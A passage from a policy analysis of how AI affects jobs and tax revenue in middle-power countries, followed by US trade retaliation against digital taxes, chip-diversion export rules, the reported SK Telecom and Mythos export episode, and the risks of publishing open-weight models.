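Labour law may also matter. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey compared hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In occupations where AI could automate many tasks, postings fell by 6.1% on average, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). The fall was smaller in countries with good digital infrastructure and larger in those with strict employment protection, probably because firms there hesitate to hire people they may not need later and can't easily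 dismiss. The infrastructure result gives Leicht some support, while the one on employment protection suggests another reason why countries with strict dismissal rules could suffer more than America. In those countries, the harm would fall mainly on people looking for a first job, because those already in work would be fairly safe.

### Exposure and actual job loss

Most of this research starts from a measure of exposure, which estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Hernæs and Kostøl mainly use a measure for which experts and GPT-4 judged in early 2023 which tasks a language model could help someone finish in half the time or less. A task counts fully if the model alone is enough, and half if the model would also need other software. Software developers score about 0.77, office clerks 0.60 and cleaners 0.03.

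A high score doesn't mean that a job will disappear. If clerks finish their letters in half the time, their employer may need fewer clerks, or it may give them other work. Hernæs and Kostøl cite research suggesting that averages overstate the danger to jobs made up of many different tasks, because a person relieved of some tasks can do the rest better, and understate the danger to jobs built around one or two.

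The Bank of Korea has estimated that 51% of Korean jobs are significantly exposed to AI. It puts 27% of workers in a narrower group with high exposure and low complementarity, which means AI is more likely to replace them than help them (The Korea Times, 2026). These are estimates of what could happen, and the OECD's *The impact of AI on the labour market* found little evidence so far that AI had reduced total employment across OECD countries.

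Forecasts of AI's economic effects still differ widely. Humlum and Vestergaard contrast two of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade.

### Young workers in Korea

In August 2026 the Bank of Korea reported that people aged 15 to 29 had lost 285,000 jobs in four years, 94% of them in industries highly exposed to AI. Those industries include IT services, publishing and professional services, according to IANS's *AI-exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (2026). Over the same period people in their fifties gained 230,000 jobs, 173,000 of them in the exposed industries.

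Young people's share of new hires fell from 36.9% before the pandemic to 29.3% in 2024–26, Asia Business Daily reported in *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* (2026). Young people with a four-year degree used to have an unemployment rate similar to that of those with a shorter degree or none, but the rates are now 7.0% and 5.4%. This is consistent with AI taking over the analysis and paperwork that firms used to give new graduates.

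The 94% figure shows where the jobs disappeared but doesn't establish the cause. Young graduates are concentrated in the exposed industries, so they would lose many jobs there even if the main cause were the end of a hiring boom in technology. Demography contributes too, because Korea has fewer young people each year. Oh Samil, who led the research, acknowledged this when he presented an earlier round based on pension records for about 16 million people. Asia Business Daily covered that round in *AI Expansion Hits Young People Harder... 200,000 Jobs Lost Over Three Years*.

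In August 2026 he said that AI had probably accelerated changes already under way, including a long-standing preference for experienced staff. But a general slump in these industries can't be the whole explanation either, because older workers were gaining jobs in them.

The Bank of Korea also found that youth employment fell more in industries where AI automates work than in those where it assists people. A National Assembly Budget Office analysis, described in Financial News' *Job Upheaval Triggered by AI, Flexibility Needed to Boost Market Resilience* (2026), found that in occupations highly exposed to AI, companies were hiring fewer young people for routine clerical work but more for highly skilled professional jobs. Some graduates may therefore be gaining from AI while others can't find the clerical job that would have started their career.

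### Junior hiring in Britain

British evidence is mixed. *Canaries in the column* (Schlicht, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, sorted occupations into three groups by exposure to AI. Online job adverts fell by 15% in the most exposed group, 10% in the middle group and 6% in the least exposed. Customer service adverts fell by 23% and administrative ones by 22%, roughly what we would expect if companies were using AI for routine correspondence.

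The correlation is strong, but it covers only 26 broad groups of occupations. During the same years, British firms were correcting for over-hiring after the pandemic, paying higher minimum wages and employer contributions, and dealing with an energy shock. Schlicht thinks it is too early to say how much of the fall AI caused.

Klein Teeselink's study of individual firms comes closer to measuring jobs. Using job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025, he found that firms whose workforces were highly exposed to AI cut employment by 4.5% on average and junior positions by 5.8%, according to King's College London (2025). Hernæs and Kostøl summarise his British results as only 0.3% lower employment for each standard deviation of exposure, a common measure of how much firms differ. The size of the effect is unsettled, and he sorted firms by what AI could do for them rather than by whether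 they had bought it.

The UK government's *A snapshot of entry-level hiring in the UK* (2026) gives reason to doubt that juniors are suffering most. It found that entry-level hiring had fallen in line with overall hiring, which was 14% lower in April 2026 than a year earlier. Some of the steepest falls were in roles where AI has improved, but senior hiring fell in those roles too. If AI were mainly replacing beginners, senior hiring should have fallen less.

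### The Nordic registers

Denmark and Norway have records of nearly every job, so researchers can check whether the changes seen in some occupations also happened to AI-exposed workers in general.

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations that AI was expected to affect early, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects above 2%. Of the workers who saved time, 85% said they spent it on other tasks.

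The best evidence against blaming AI for the early decline in junior jobs comes from Denmark. As in other countries, fewer young people there were working in occupations exposed to AI, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had cut young workers no more than workplaces that didn't. If chatbots were replacing beginners, one would expect the companies using them most to cut first.

The study is limited because about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where their employer did not encourage their use, so the comparison is partly between more use and less. The study would also miss damage from foreign competitors if that damage fell equally on Danish firms with and without chatbots.

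Hernæs and Kostøl track employment in Norway's private sector until February 2026. Since October 2022, it has grown by 0.1% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.3% in the least exposed fifth, a negligible difference. Employment of software developers aged 21 to 30 has dropped quickly, while employment of older developers has mostly held steady or grown. Exposed occupations as a whole show no such gap between younger and older workers, so looking only at programmers would give a misleading picture of AI's effect on young people's jobs.

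The estimate for young Norwegians is a 2% gain relative to the least exposed group, with a margin of error that runs from about a 2% loss to a 7% gain. Even that range may be too narrow, because exposed and unexposed occupations were already moving apart by similar or larger amounts before ChatGPT. The authors therefore say only that they can't detect an effect.

Results from other Nordic countries differ. Hernæs and Kostøl report that in Sweden, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 5.5% by the first half of 2025, while employment of the oldest workers had risen by 1.3%. The Swedish researchers also examined job postings and attributed part of the decline in postings to higher interest rates. Research on Finland found no clear effect.

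### The American comparison and remote work

The best-known warning comes from a US study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, who used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. By September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by about 14% relative to the least exposed jobs within the same firms. That is more than twice the Swedish figure, and the gap has widened since. The studies use different methods, so exact comparisons are risky, but they don't suggest that young workers elsewhere have been hit harder than Americans so far.

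Remote work may explain part of the pattern. Teaching a beginner is harder when colleagues are at home, so a company may prefer someone who already knows the job. The jobs AI can help with most are often ones people can do from home, so the effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The broken ladder*, tried to separate the effects of remote work and AI on early-career hiring, using 243 million hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they estimated both effects together, remote work still predicted the decline in early-career hiring, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. By 2025, early-career workers' share of new hires was 8 to 11% below its 2019 level in all four countries, according to the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work,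 not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*. This decline is less reassuring than the British government's finding, though the two use different starting dates and definitions of a junior hire.

The timing supports the remote-work explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline in junior hiring started in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. It is therefore hard to attribute the start of the decline to ChatGPT, though AI could have made it worse later. The American gap persists after accounting for remote work but shrinks after accounting for education. Remote work may also have made junior jobs easier to hand to AI, by splitting them into written tasks that are as easy to send to a machine as to a colleague.

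If remote work is the cause, better training and more time in the office could help middle powers, and foreign AI developers have little to do with the problem. If AI is the cause, the pressure will probably grow as models improve.

### What remains unknown about AI agents

The Danish records end in December 2024, and the survey asked about chatbots, which mostly answer questions and draft text for someone who stays in charge. An agent that handles an insurance claim from the first email to the payment could have a very different effect. The exposure scores from early 2023 are also a poor guide to that effect, because they measure whether a language model speeds up individual tasks, not whether a system can do a whole job.

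The Norwegian data hint that agents may already be affecting young workers. Hernæs and Kostøl also ranked occupations by how often people using Anthropic's Claude delegate a whole task rather than work through it with the model. Young workers in the occupations with the most delegation began to fall behind more visibly from the second half of 2025. The difference over the whole period is not statistically significant, and Claude's users may not be typical of Norwegian workplaces. But delegation is closer to what agents do than ordinary chatbot use is, so an effect of agents should appear early in these occupations.

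No one has yet tested Leicht's claim that AI-using workers are harder to replace with agents. Testing it would require following workplaces that introduce agents and comparing job losses where staff already used AI heavily with losses where they didn't. Researchers in Denmark are well placed to do this because they can link workers' reported AI use to what later happens to their jobs. Danish results would still reveal little about a call centre in Manila, where a client in Texas may decide whether to introduce agents.

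## Who collects the revenue, and what limits a government's response

When an AI agent takes over a claims handler's work, the government loses the tax on that worker's wages and may have to support them. Leicht notes that part of the old wage goes to a foreign provider as a fee, while the rest becomes profit for the employer, and most governments tax profits less heavily than wages. Government revenue can therefore fall even as AI makes the economy richer.

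### What the state loses on one job

Suppose a job costs the employer w a year, including social contributions, and the state takes a share t of that in income tax and contributions. A foreign AI service does the same work for p. The employer's profit rises by w − p, which the state taxes at rate c. The state's revenue changes by

c(w − p) − tw

If w is 100, p is 30, t is 45% and c is 25%, the state collects 17.5 in extra tax on profits and loses 45 in tax on the wage, a net loss of 27.5. It breaks even if people earn new wages worth about 61% of the lost ones (27.5 divided by 45). If ten clerks lose their jobs and six find equally well-paid work, the treasury almost breaks even.

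Rewriting the formula as −(t − c)w − cp separates the two shifts. Turning wages into profit costs the state 20, and sending the fee abroad costs it another 7.5. So nearly three-quarters of the loss would remain even if a domestic company supplied the AI and paid 25% tax on the whole fee. If that company spent the fee on local salaries instead, the loss would fall further, to 14.

The formula covers only the first effect of a single replacement. It leaves out unemployment benefits and the consumption tax the worker no longer pays, which add to the state's loss. It also leaves out growth, since cheaper claims handling might let an insurer sell more policies and hire salespeople, who pay tax too. Lower prices could increase or reduce the loss. If competition forces the insurer to pass the whole saving on to customers, there is no extra profit to tax and the state at first loses the full 45,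 but it recovers some of that when customers spend their savings of 70 on other things.

### The same sum with real tax rates

In 2025 Germany took 49.3% of the cost of employing a single, childless worker on the average wage, according to the OECD. This figure includes income tax and the social contributions of both worker and employer, but not consumption tax. Germany's combined national and local tax rate on company profits was 29.9%, according to *Corporate Income Tax Rates in Europe, 2025* (Enache, 2025). If a company replaced a worker who cost 100 with the same AI service at 30, the German state would gain 20.9 in tax on the added profit and lose 49.3 in tax and contributions on the worker's employment. The table repeats the calculation for two other countries and for the OECD average, using the average corporate rate from the OECD's *Statutory corporate income tax rates*.

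| | Tax on labour | Tax on profit | Change in revenue per 100 of labour cost | Share of lost wages to re-earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 49.3% | 29.9% | −28.4 | 58% |
| France | 47.2% | 25.8% | −29.1 | 62% |
| United Kingdom | 32.4% | 25.0% | −14.9 | 46% |
| OECD average | 35.1% | 24.1% | −18.2 | 52% |

Germany and France lose almost twice as much revenue as Britain because they finance so much of their welfare states from wages. Korea collects only 24.8% of labour costs in tax, so it has less to lose per job. But a low tax on labour also leaves a state with less money to support people who lose their jobs.

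The US government would lose much less revenue if an American employer replaced the same worker. The United States takes 30.0% of labour costs and taxes profits at 25.6%, and the fee stays in the country. If the whole fee were profit, the loss would be 4.4. That assumption is optimistic, because AI companies spend heavily on chips and data centres and may report little profit for years. Even so, the comparison supports Leicht's view that Americans have a better chance of paying for retraining and income support out of the growth AI brings.

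The German figure probably overstates the loss, because it leaves out the tax shareholders pay on dividends. If German shareholders receive the profit as dividends, they pay a further tax of about 26%, which brings the total on distributed profits to roughly 48%, almost as much as on wages. The loss then falls to about 15. The state collects less dividend tax if the company keeps the profit or its shareholders live abroad. The headline rates also ignore deductions and special regimes, and Germany's corporate tax is among those the Tax Foundation lists for reform over the coming years.

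### Taxing profits

A government could make up the lost revenue by raising the corporate tax rate. In the first example, the rate would have to reach 64% for the tax on the employer's saving to replace the tax on the wage. The actual rate would not need to be that high, because it would apply to all company profits, not just savings from AI. Leicht objects to raising taxes on all companies for this purpose. A bakery that has never used AI, for example, would pay more to replace the tax lost on the wages of an insurer's clerks.

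Governments have mostly cut corporate tax rates instead. The average rate in OECD countries fell from 32.3% in 2000 to 24.1% in 2025, though it has held steady in recent years. France went against the trend with a two-year surcharge that took its top rate to 36.1%, so raising rates is possible. But large multinationals can move profits and investment abroad, and they paid 44.5% of corporate tax in 2023 across the 60 jurisdictions that supplied data, according to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026).

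More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for multinationals with revenue above €750 million, to make moving profits to tax havens less attractive. The minimum helps a country like Germany keep the tax on its own insurers' savings, because they gain less from booking profits elsewhere. It does little to help Germany tax the provider's fee, because a provider that reports its profit in California already pays more than 15% there, and the rules don't let Germany tax a share of that profit just because the customers are German. A companion plan would have moved some taxing rights to the customers' countries, but it never came into force. In January 2026 governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main parts of the minimum tax, after Congress had considered a retaliatory tax on foreign investors.

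### Taxing revenue or tokens

A digital services tax applies to a company's revenue from customers in the country, so the government doesn't have to settle where the company makes its profit. European Council president António Costa proposed a 3% tax for the whole EU on 21 November 2026, in place of a disputed corporate levy, according to Euronews' *EU budget* (2026). It would apply to companies with worldwide revenue above €750 million and at least €50 million in Europe.

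The tax would cover online advertising, digital marketplaces and the sale of user data, and would raise around €35 billion over seven years, according to *U.S. Consumer Watchdog Slams Proposed European Digital Services Tax* (2026) by the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an American group that opposes the tax. That list does not include AI subscriptions. If the EU added them, a 3% tax on a fee of 30 would bring in 0.9, about a thirtieth of the 27.5 that the state lost. The money would also go to the EU budget, while national governments and social insurance funds would bear most of the loss.

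A token tax would target AI directly. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers commonly charge by the token. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in 2025 that governments might take perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models, which would again bring in 0.9. The number of tokens is also a crude measure of value, because a model may use as many on a routine form as on a legal opinion worth thousands of euros. Companies could avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on their own machines, unless tax inspectors found a way to meter those machines.

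In the first example, a levy large enough to replace the lost income tax would be about 36.7 on a fee of 30. Part of it would only offset the corporate tax that the insurer no longer pays on its smaller profit. The AI would then cost the insurer 66.7, still a third less than the clerk, and the treasury would be no worse off. But a rival insurer in a country without the levy would pay 30 for the same work, and could use the difference to undercut the German one. Such a levy is therefore most plausible for services that customers can't easily buy from abroad.

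### American retaliation

Even a 3% tax has drawn US threats out of proportion to the money involved. In 2021 the United States announced 25% tariffs on certain goods from Austria, Britain, India, Italy, Spain and Turkey because of their digital taxes, then immediately suspended them for 180 days of talks, according to One News Page's *U.S. Imposes Tariffs on Six Countries Over Digital Taxes*. The tariffs followed a year-long investigation, so governments had some warning.

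Canada had much less time. Its 3% tax applied to revenue from 2022 onward, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports went to the United States, so Canada stood to lose far more than the tax could raise. On 29 June the Canadian government announced that it would drop the tax, and the talks resumed. In October Trump ended them again, this time over an Ontario government television advert against tariffs.

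Not every country has had to give in as Canada did. Britain kept its 2% digital services tax when it reached a trade deal with Trump in May 2025. A country's chances of keeping such a tax seem to depend on how much it sells to the United States, what else is being negotiated, and how much Washington cares about the tax at the time.

Trump escalated the threat on 26 June 2026, promising an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax and saying it would override existing trade agreements. CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* cites a Tax Foundation count that about half of the OECD's European members had proposed, announced or introduced such a tax. Leicht notes that fines on technology companies could bring in money that a government can't raise through tax, but fines carry risks too. In July Trump said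 that the United States would investigate the EU's trade practices over what he called unfair fines on technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*.

An immediate tariff of that size may be harder to impose than Trump suggested. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had introduced under emergency powers. The administration has since relied on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which requires an investigation, findings and public comment, as Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* explains. This process gives the target months to negotiate, but the resulting tariffs are harder to overturn in court. Other laws may let the president act faster.

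On 25 November 2026 the US Trade Representative used Section 301 to propose tariffs on 14 economies that produce about 65% of GDP outside the US. The proposed rate for the EU, Japan and South Korea is up to 15%. For 11 of the 14, the notices include a higher alternative rate (20% for the EU) that could apply if Washington finds their commitments unsatisfactory, according to the National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*. The official complaint is about excess manufacturing capacity, not digital taxes, but a government weighing a new tax on American companies has to expect that Washington will consider the whole relationship when it sets the final rate. Hearings begin on 25 January 2027.

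The Braumiller Group's *Proposed Section 301 Tariffs May Affect 15 Economies* (2026) explicitly lists Brazil's insufficient reform of digital trade among the American grounds for proposing changes to existing tariffs, along with deforestation, ethanol and several other disputes.

EU leaders discussed Costa's levy the day after the November proposals. The US State Department had already opposed any EU-wide digital tax as unfair to American companies. France, Italy, Spain and Denmark supported the levy, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands were reluctant, Germany was willing to consider it and Ireland was firmly against it, according to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*. Ireland alone could block it, because a new EU tax needs every member's consent. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen still reported "broad support" after the meeting, according to The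 Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts*. The leaders did not settle the budget. As of early December 2026, the levy is a serious proposal that could still face an Irish veto or American tariffs.

### Owning part of the companies

Instead of taxing foreign AI companies, a state can own shares in them. Norway's sovereign wealth fund already does this on a large scale, investing oil money in companies around the world, including many American technology firms. This has not led to tariff threats, because the Norwegian state is just another shareholder.

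Such a fund would need a lot of starting capital. At a yearly return of 4%, replacing the lost 27.5 would take a fund of nearly 690, or almost seven years of the worker's full cost. A country without oil money would have to borrow that or raise taxes now. Share prices already include the profits investors expect, so a fund bought at market prices earns more than an ordinary return only if AI companies do better than expected. The fund works best as insurance, because it would pay more the more of the world's income AI companies took. It could also lose money if the state bought shares in the wrong companies.

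Leicht instead suggests getting the shares by trading valuable national data for a lasting part of an AI company's profits. This avoids the up-front cost but requires data that a developer wants and can't get more cheaply elsewhere. He has little hope that the US government will share the proceeds voluntarily. Some researchers have proposed taxing American AI companies to fund welfare abroad, but he thinks an American government would feel no more responsible for workers abroad than the rest of the world felt for Detroit's car workers.

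### Laws that keep people in the job

A government could also try to stop AI from replacing workers by passing human-in-the-loop laws, which require a person to check or approve what an AI system does. Many such laws exist for good reasons of safety or fairness, for example to let someone challenge a refused loan, but they are an expensive way to save jobs. For every 100 that the insurer must spend on an unnecessary clerk, the state gains 45 in labour tax and loses 25 in profit tax, a net gain of 20. The clerk takes home 55, and the country loses whatever else the clerk could have produced.

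Leicht's larger worry in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* is that this kind of protection spreads. If German insurers must keep staff they don't need, German manufacturers pay more for insurance, and a manufacturer with several such suppliers may struggle to sell abroad and then ask for protection as well. Leicht compares the effect with high energy prices, which have made some countries' factories uncompetitive. He also doubts that a country could shelter its workers for a decade and then open up. Taiwan and South Korea did something similar, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time, which today's ageing middle powers are unlikely to do.

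His argument is strongest when applied to a broad attempt to keep foreign AI out. It is weaker when applied to a narrow rule about work with little foreign competition, such as notarising house sales, where the main cost is higher fees for people at home. He also thinks delay leaves workers less practised with AI and so easier to replace later, but this depends on his untested claim that using AI protects workers.

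American pressure may limit these laws too. Leicht expects Washington to defend its AI developers against foreign regulation by using trade measures, military and intelligence support, and eventually access to AI itself as leverage. A law requiring German insurers to employ a claims reviewer, whichever country's model they use, should cause less trouble than one aimed at American developers. But if it sharply reduced subscriptions to their models, those developers would have reason to complain.

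### Wage subsidies

A subsidy keeps the worker employed at no extra cost to the employer. In the first example, the insurer would need 70 a year to make the clerk as cheap as the AI. The state would pay 70 to keep 45 in tax, leaving it 25 worse off than if it let the job disappear.

Unemployment benefits can reverse that result. The clerk takes home 55, so a benefit of 60% of take-home pay would cost the state 33. The subsidy is therefore 8 cheaper for as long as the clerk would otherwise be out of work, but it stops being cheaper once the clerk could have found another job. The state also can't easily tell which jobs are at risk, so it would pay many employers for workers they meant to keep anyway. If the price of the AI service fell from 30 to 10, the subsidy would have to rise to 90.

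Subsidies make the most sense when the gap between worker and machine is small, or for a limited time while a worker retrains. A cut in social contributions for low-paid or newly hired workers has a similar effect and needs less paperwork, though the state must find the money for pensions and health care elsewhere.

### Why the loss may be smaller

Citizens can benefit from AI even if their government captures none of an AI company's profit. If claims handling becomes cheaper and insurance premiums fall, German households have more to spend. Leicht accepts that countries without frontier AI would probably go on getting richer and healthier, but he worries about how far they would fall behind the leaders. A treasury can collect some of the gains through taxes on sales and new jobs, but it is harder to do so quickly enough to help the first people to lose out.

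Competition between AI companies could also keep more of the money at home. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a country may do well if models become interchangeable, or if most revenue goes to the businesses that use them, but he considers both outcomes uncertain. He expects agents, which developers train for particular kinds of work in specially built practice environments, to stay more distinct than general models. Even if agents do become interchangeable, he thinks chipmakers and cloud companies may collect the profits as long as computing power is scarce, and the most important of these companies are American.

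So far, the close race between American and Chinese models and DeepSeek's low prices count against his view. But lower prices help the treasury less than the insurer. Even if the AI in the first example cost nothing, the state would still lose 20, because profit would still replace a more heavily taxed wage. A very cheap agent would also be worth using for jobs where a more expensive one would not.

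A provider can't move a data centre and its power connection the way it moves profits, so a state can tax the land, the electricity and the operator's staff. It will probably collect little from the operator's profit. If 10 of the fee of 30 paid for computing in a German data centre with a 10% profit margin, the corporate tax would be about 0.3. The developer can also send its customers' requests to a data centre in another country if taxes rise too far, and governments competing for these sites may offer tax breaks.

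## How a country comes to be blamed for spreading dangerous AI

A country that attracts data centres may be blamed for who rents them. In November 2026 the United States put new licence requirements on advanced chips bound for five countries because it feared China would end up using them. In June the White House had reportedly asked Anthropic to cut off a South Korean company over alleged ties to China. Other grounds for blame are still mostly predictions. Leicht expects Washington to object if a middle power publishes the weights of a strong model, and a country that relies on Chinese open-weight models might also be suspected.

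### Chips that end up working for China

Suppose a company in Malaysia buys a thousand advanced Nvidia chips. It could ship them to China without a licence, which would break American law, or keep them in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese developer over the internet. The developer can train its model either way, so American officials now treat both as ways round the same controls.

The best-known suspect is Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that sells computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia, some of them in Malaysia. It is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Its deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Treasury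 Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that several federal agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a list of suspected smugglers, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*. The Commerce Department had not listed the company by mid-November.

Washington contributed to the confusion about who could buy chips. Quartz (2026) reports that after Washington announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion framework, Chinese companies may have acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. A year later, the Commerce Department clarified that a 2023 requirement still applied: any buyer with a Chinese headquarters or parent company needs a licence, even in Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. A Malaysian official could fairly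 reply that American exporters had misread the rule too.

The November rule shifted the focus from suspect companies to whole countries. Commerce Secretary Lutnick determined that the five countries it names, including Malaysia and Singapore, presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The rule exempts chips going to companies with American headquarters if those companies meet reporting requirements, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor, so suspicion of diversion can leave a country more dependent on American providers.

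The part of the rule that covers data centres everywhere applies from roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can in theory do at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so 750 of them would need more than four years to reach the 10^26 operations that Schwab and colleagues use as their test for a frontier model. The rule will therefore affect many rentals far too small for frontier training.

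Not all American politicians have blamed the host countries. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, spoke only of loopholes that China had exploited. But the Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or additions to the Entity List, which restricts sales of American goods to the foreign parties on it. A government might therefore be penalized for failing to supervise a private company.

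Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reports. Collecting both makes sense, because a data centre that uses far less power than its declared chips need may no longer have the chips.

The United Arab Emirates had to overcome American doubts before it could import advanced chips. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that getting permission was already difficult, so the country couldn't ask for much more in its data-centre deals. Suspicion can therefore weaken a country's bargaining position even if nobody proves that a chip went missing.

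### What happened with SK Telecom

The claim that a South Korean company helped bring about the June 2026 directive rests on a series of reports with unnamed sources. The first, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), appeared on 13 June, the day after the directive. Albergotti quoted one person who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. It remained unclear which group it was.

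On 15 June the Washington Post, citing two anonymous White House officials, reported that the administration had been considering controls for several weeks (Asia Business Daily, *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*). The Post described a Korean telecoms company without naming it. Wired later identified it as SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator (Tom's Hardware, *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier at the center of Anthropic's*).

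Together these reports give a fairly clear sequence of events. According to Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, Anthropic showed the administration a list of 111 organisations it planned to add to Project Glasswing, then disclosed that roughly 50 others already had access. SK Telecom was one of them. In early June the White House asked Anthropic to revoke the company's access, and Anthropic did so immediately. Wired reports that nobody was threatening export controls at that stage. Days later Amazon warned officials about Fable 5's safeguards, and the directive followed.

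SK Telecom denies any ties to China and says the anonymous claims "lack verified facts". Its business there is tiny, with seven employees and about $1.9 million in revenue in 2024. But it formed a joint venture with the state-owned operator China Unicom in 2004, and it held a stake in China Unicom until 2009.

Tom's Hardware attributes the American concern to the parent company, SK Group, whose other businesses have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. That does not easily explain why SK hynix, the group's memory-chip maker, received Mythos in the same expansion.

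The affair's contribution to the directive is harder to establish. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the export controls. That could be true even if officials had complained about SK Telecom earlier. Politico, as cited in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, reported that officials considered Amazon's findings sufficient proof of a security problem. Gizmodo interprets the Post's story to mean that the controls were already in preparation and Amazon's warning was the last straw. It also repeats the Post's disclosure that the newspaper's owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman.

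According to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, the Post reported that the Korean case made officials less willing to trust Anthropic. This is the most plausible reading, but it does not establish that Korea caused the ban. Officials seem to have blamed the developer for poor vetting more than the Korean government.

Other Korean companies were embarrassed too, because the Post didn't name the operator and all three of the country's big operators had to deny involvement. Anthropic doesn't appear to have been put off. It opened an office in Seoul on 17 June and named SK Telecom among its local partners in an agreement with the Korean science ministry.

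### Running Chinese open-weight models

A Brazilian hospital that downloads a Chinese model gives criminals nothing new, because they can download the same file. A Brazilian company would give them something new if it made the model better at attacking software and published the result. Washington is more likely to criticize ordinary users like the hospital for helping a Chinese competitor, or for relying on a model built by copying American ones, than for spreading dangerous AI.

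So far the United States has acted mainly against Chinese developers. After two months of talk that it would add Chinese open-weight companies to the Entity List over distillation, it had not done so by mid-October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Zhou describes a mix of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open-weight models. In November, the US government and American companies tightened Chinese developers' access to chips and American models, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. None of these measures punishes a foreign hospital or bank for running a Chinese model.

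The November chip rule can still affect a country that hosts these models, depending on who rents the machines. If a Malaysian data centre serves Malaysian banks with a downloaded copy of Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, it isn't providing computing power to a Chinese company. But if Moonshot rents the same machines to serve its own customers, the data centre is providing computing power to a Chinese company, and above the threshold the chips need an American licence. A government that wants to use Chinese models without attracting suspicion has good reason to let a local operator run them.

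### Publishing a strong model

The developer of a closed model can still look for misuse, ban users and improve safeguards after release. Britain's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that none of this works on published copies of a model running on private machines.

Leicht objects on security grounds to a fast follower, a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier, because of this loss of control. By publishing its models, such a developer would put Americans "on a clock for every defensive operation". Suppose that in January an American developer finishes a model that can find serious flaws in banking software, and lets banks use it first. If a French developer publishes an equally capable model in May, the banks will have had about four months to fix those flaws before attackers could use the French model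 to find them.

The harm the French model does depends on what else is available. If a Chinese developer would have published an equivalent in June, France has shortened the time for repairs by one month. If the Chinese model came out in April, the French one makes little difference. If nobody else would have matched it for a year, France has left the banks with eight fewer months for repairs.

Leicht's commercial objection, that a free model would undercut American developers, applies even if the model isn't dangerous. An excellent translation model could take customers from them without helping hackers, and a model that was only good at breaking into computers might take very little of their business.

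The US government could present American companies' lost sales as a security problem, particularly if it believes the companies need the revenue to stay ahead of China. But a French government could reasonably call those losses ordinary competition. Safety testing can't resolve the commercial objection, because making a free model safer doesn't reduce the number of customers it takes from American companies.

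A developer that trails the frontier may also be accused of copying if it learns from American models. Leicht distinguishes a developer that does all its own research, a few months behind the frontier, from one that imitates the frontier, perhaps by distilling American models. The independent developer costs nearly as much as a frontier one, so imitation is tempting. But American companies already accuse Chinese developers of distillation and would probably object if a European one did the same.

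A country can protect itself against a cut-off without publishing its model's weights. France, for example, could keep the weights secret and serve its hospitals and firms from French data centres, where no foreign government could withdraw the model. The charge that France was endangering security would mostly disappear, unless someone stole the weights. American developers would still face a competitor. France would lose some advantages of openness, such as improvements by outsiders and the trust of foreign users who want to run the model themselves.

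### How far open models are behind

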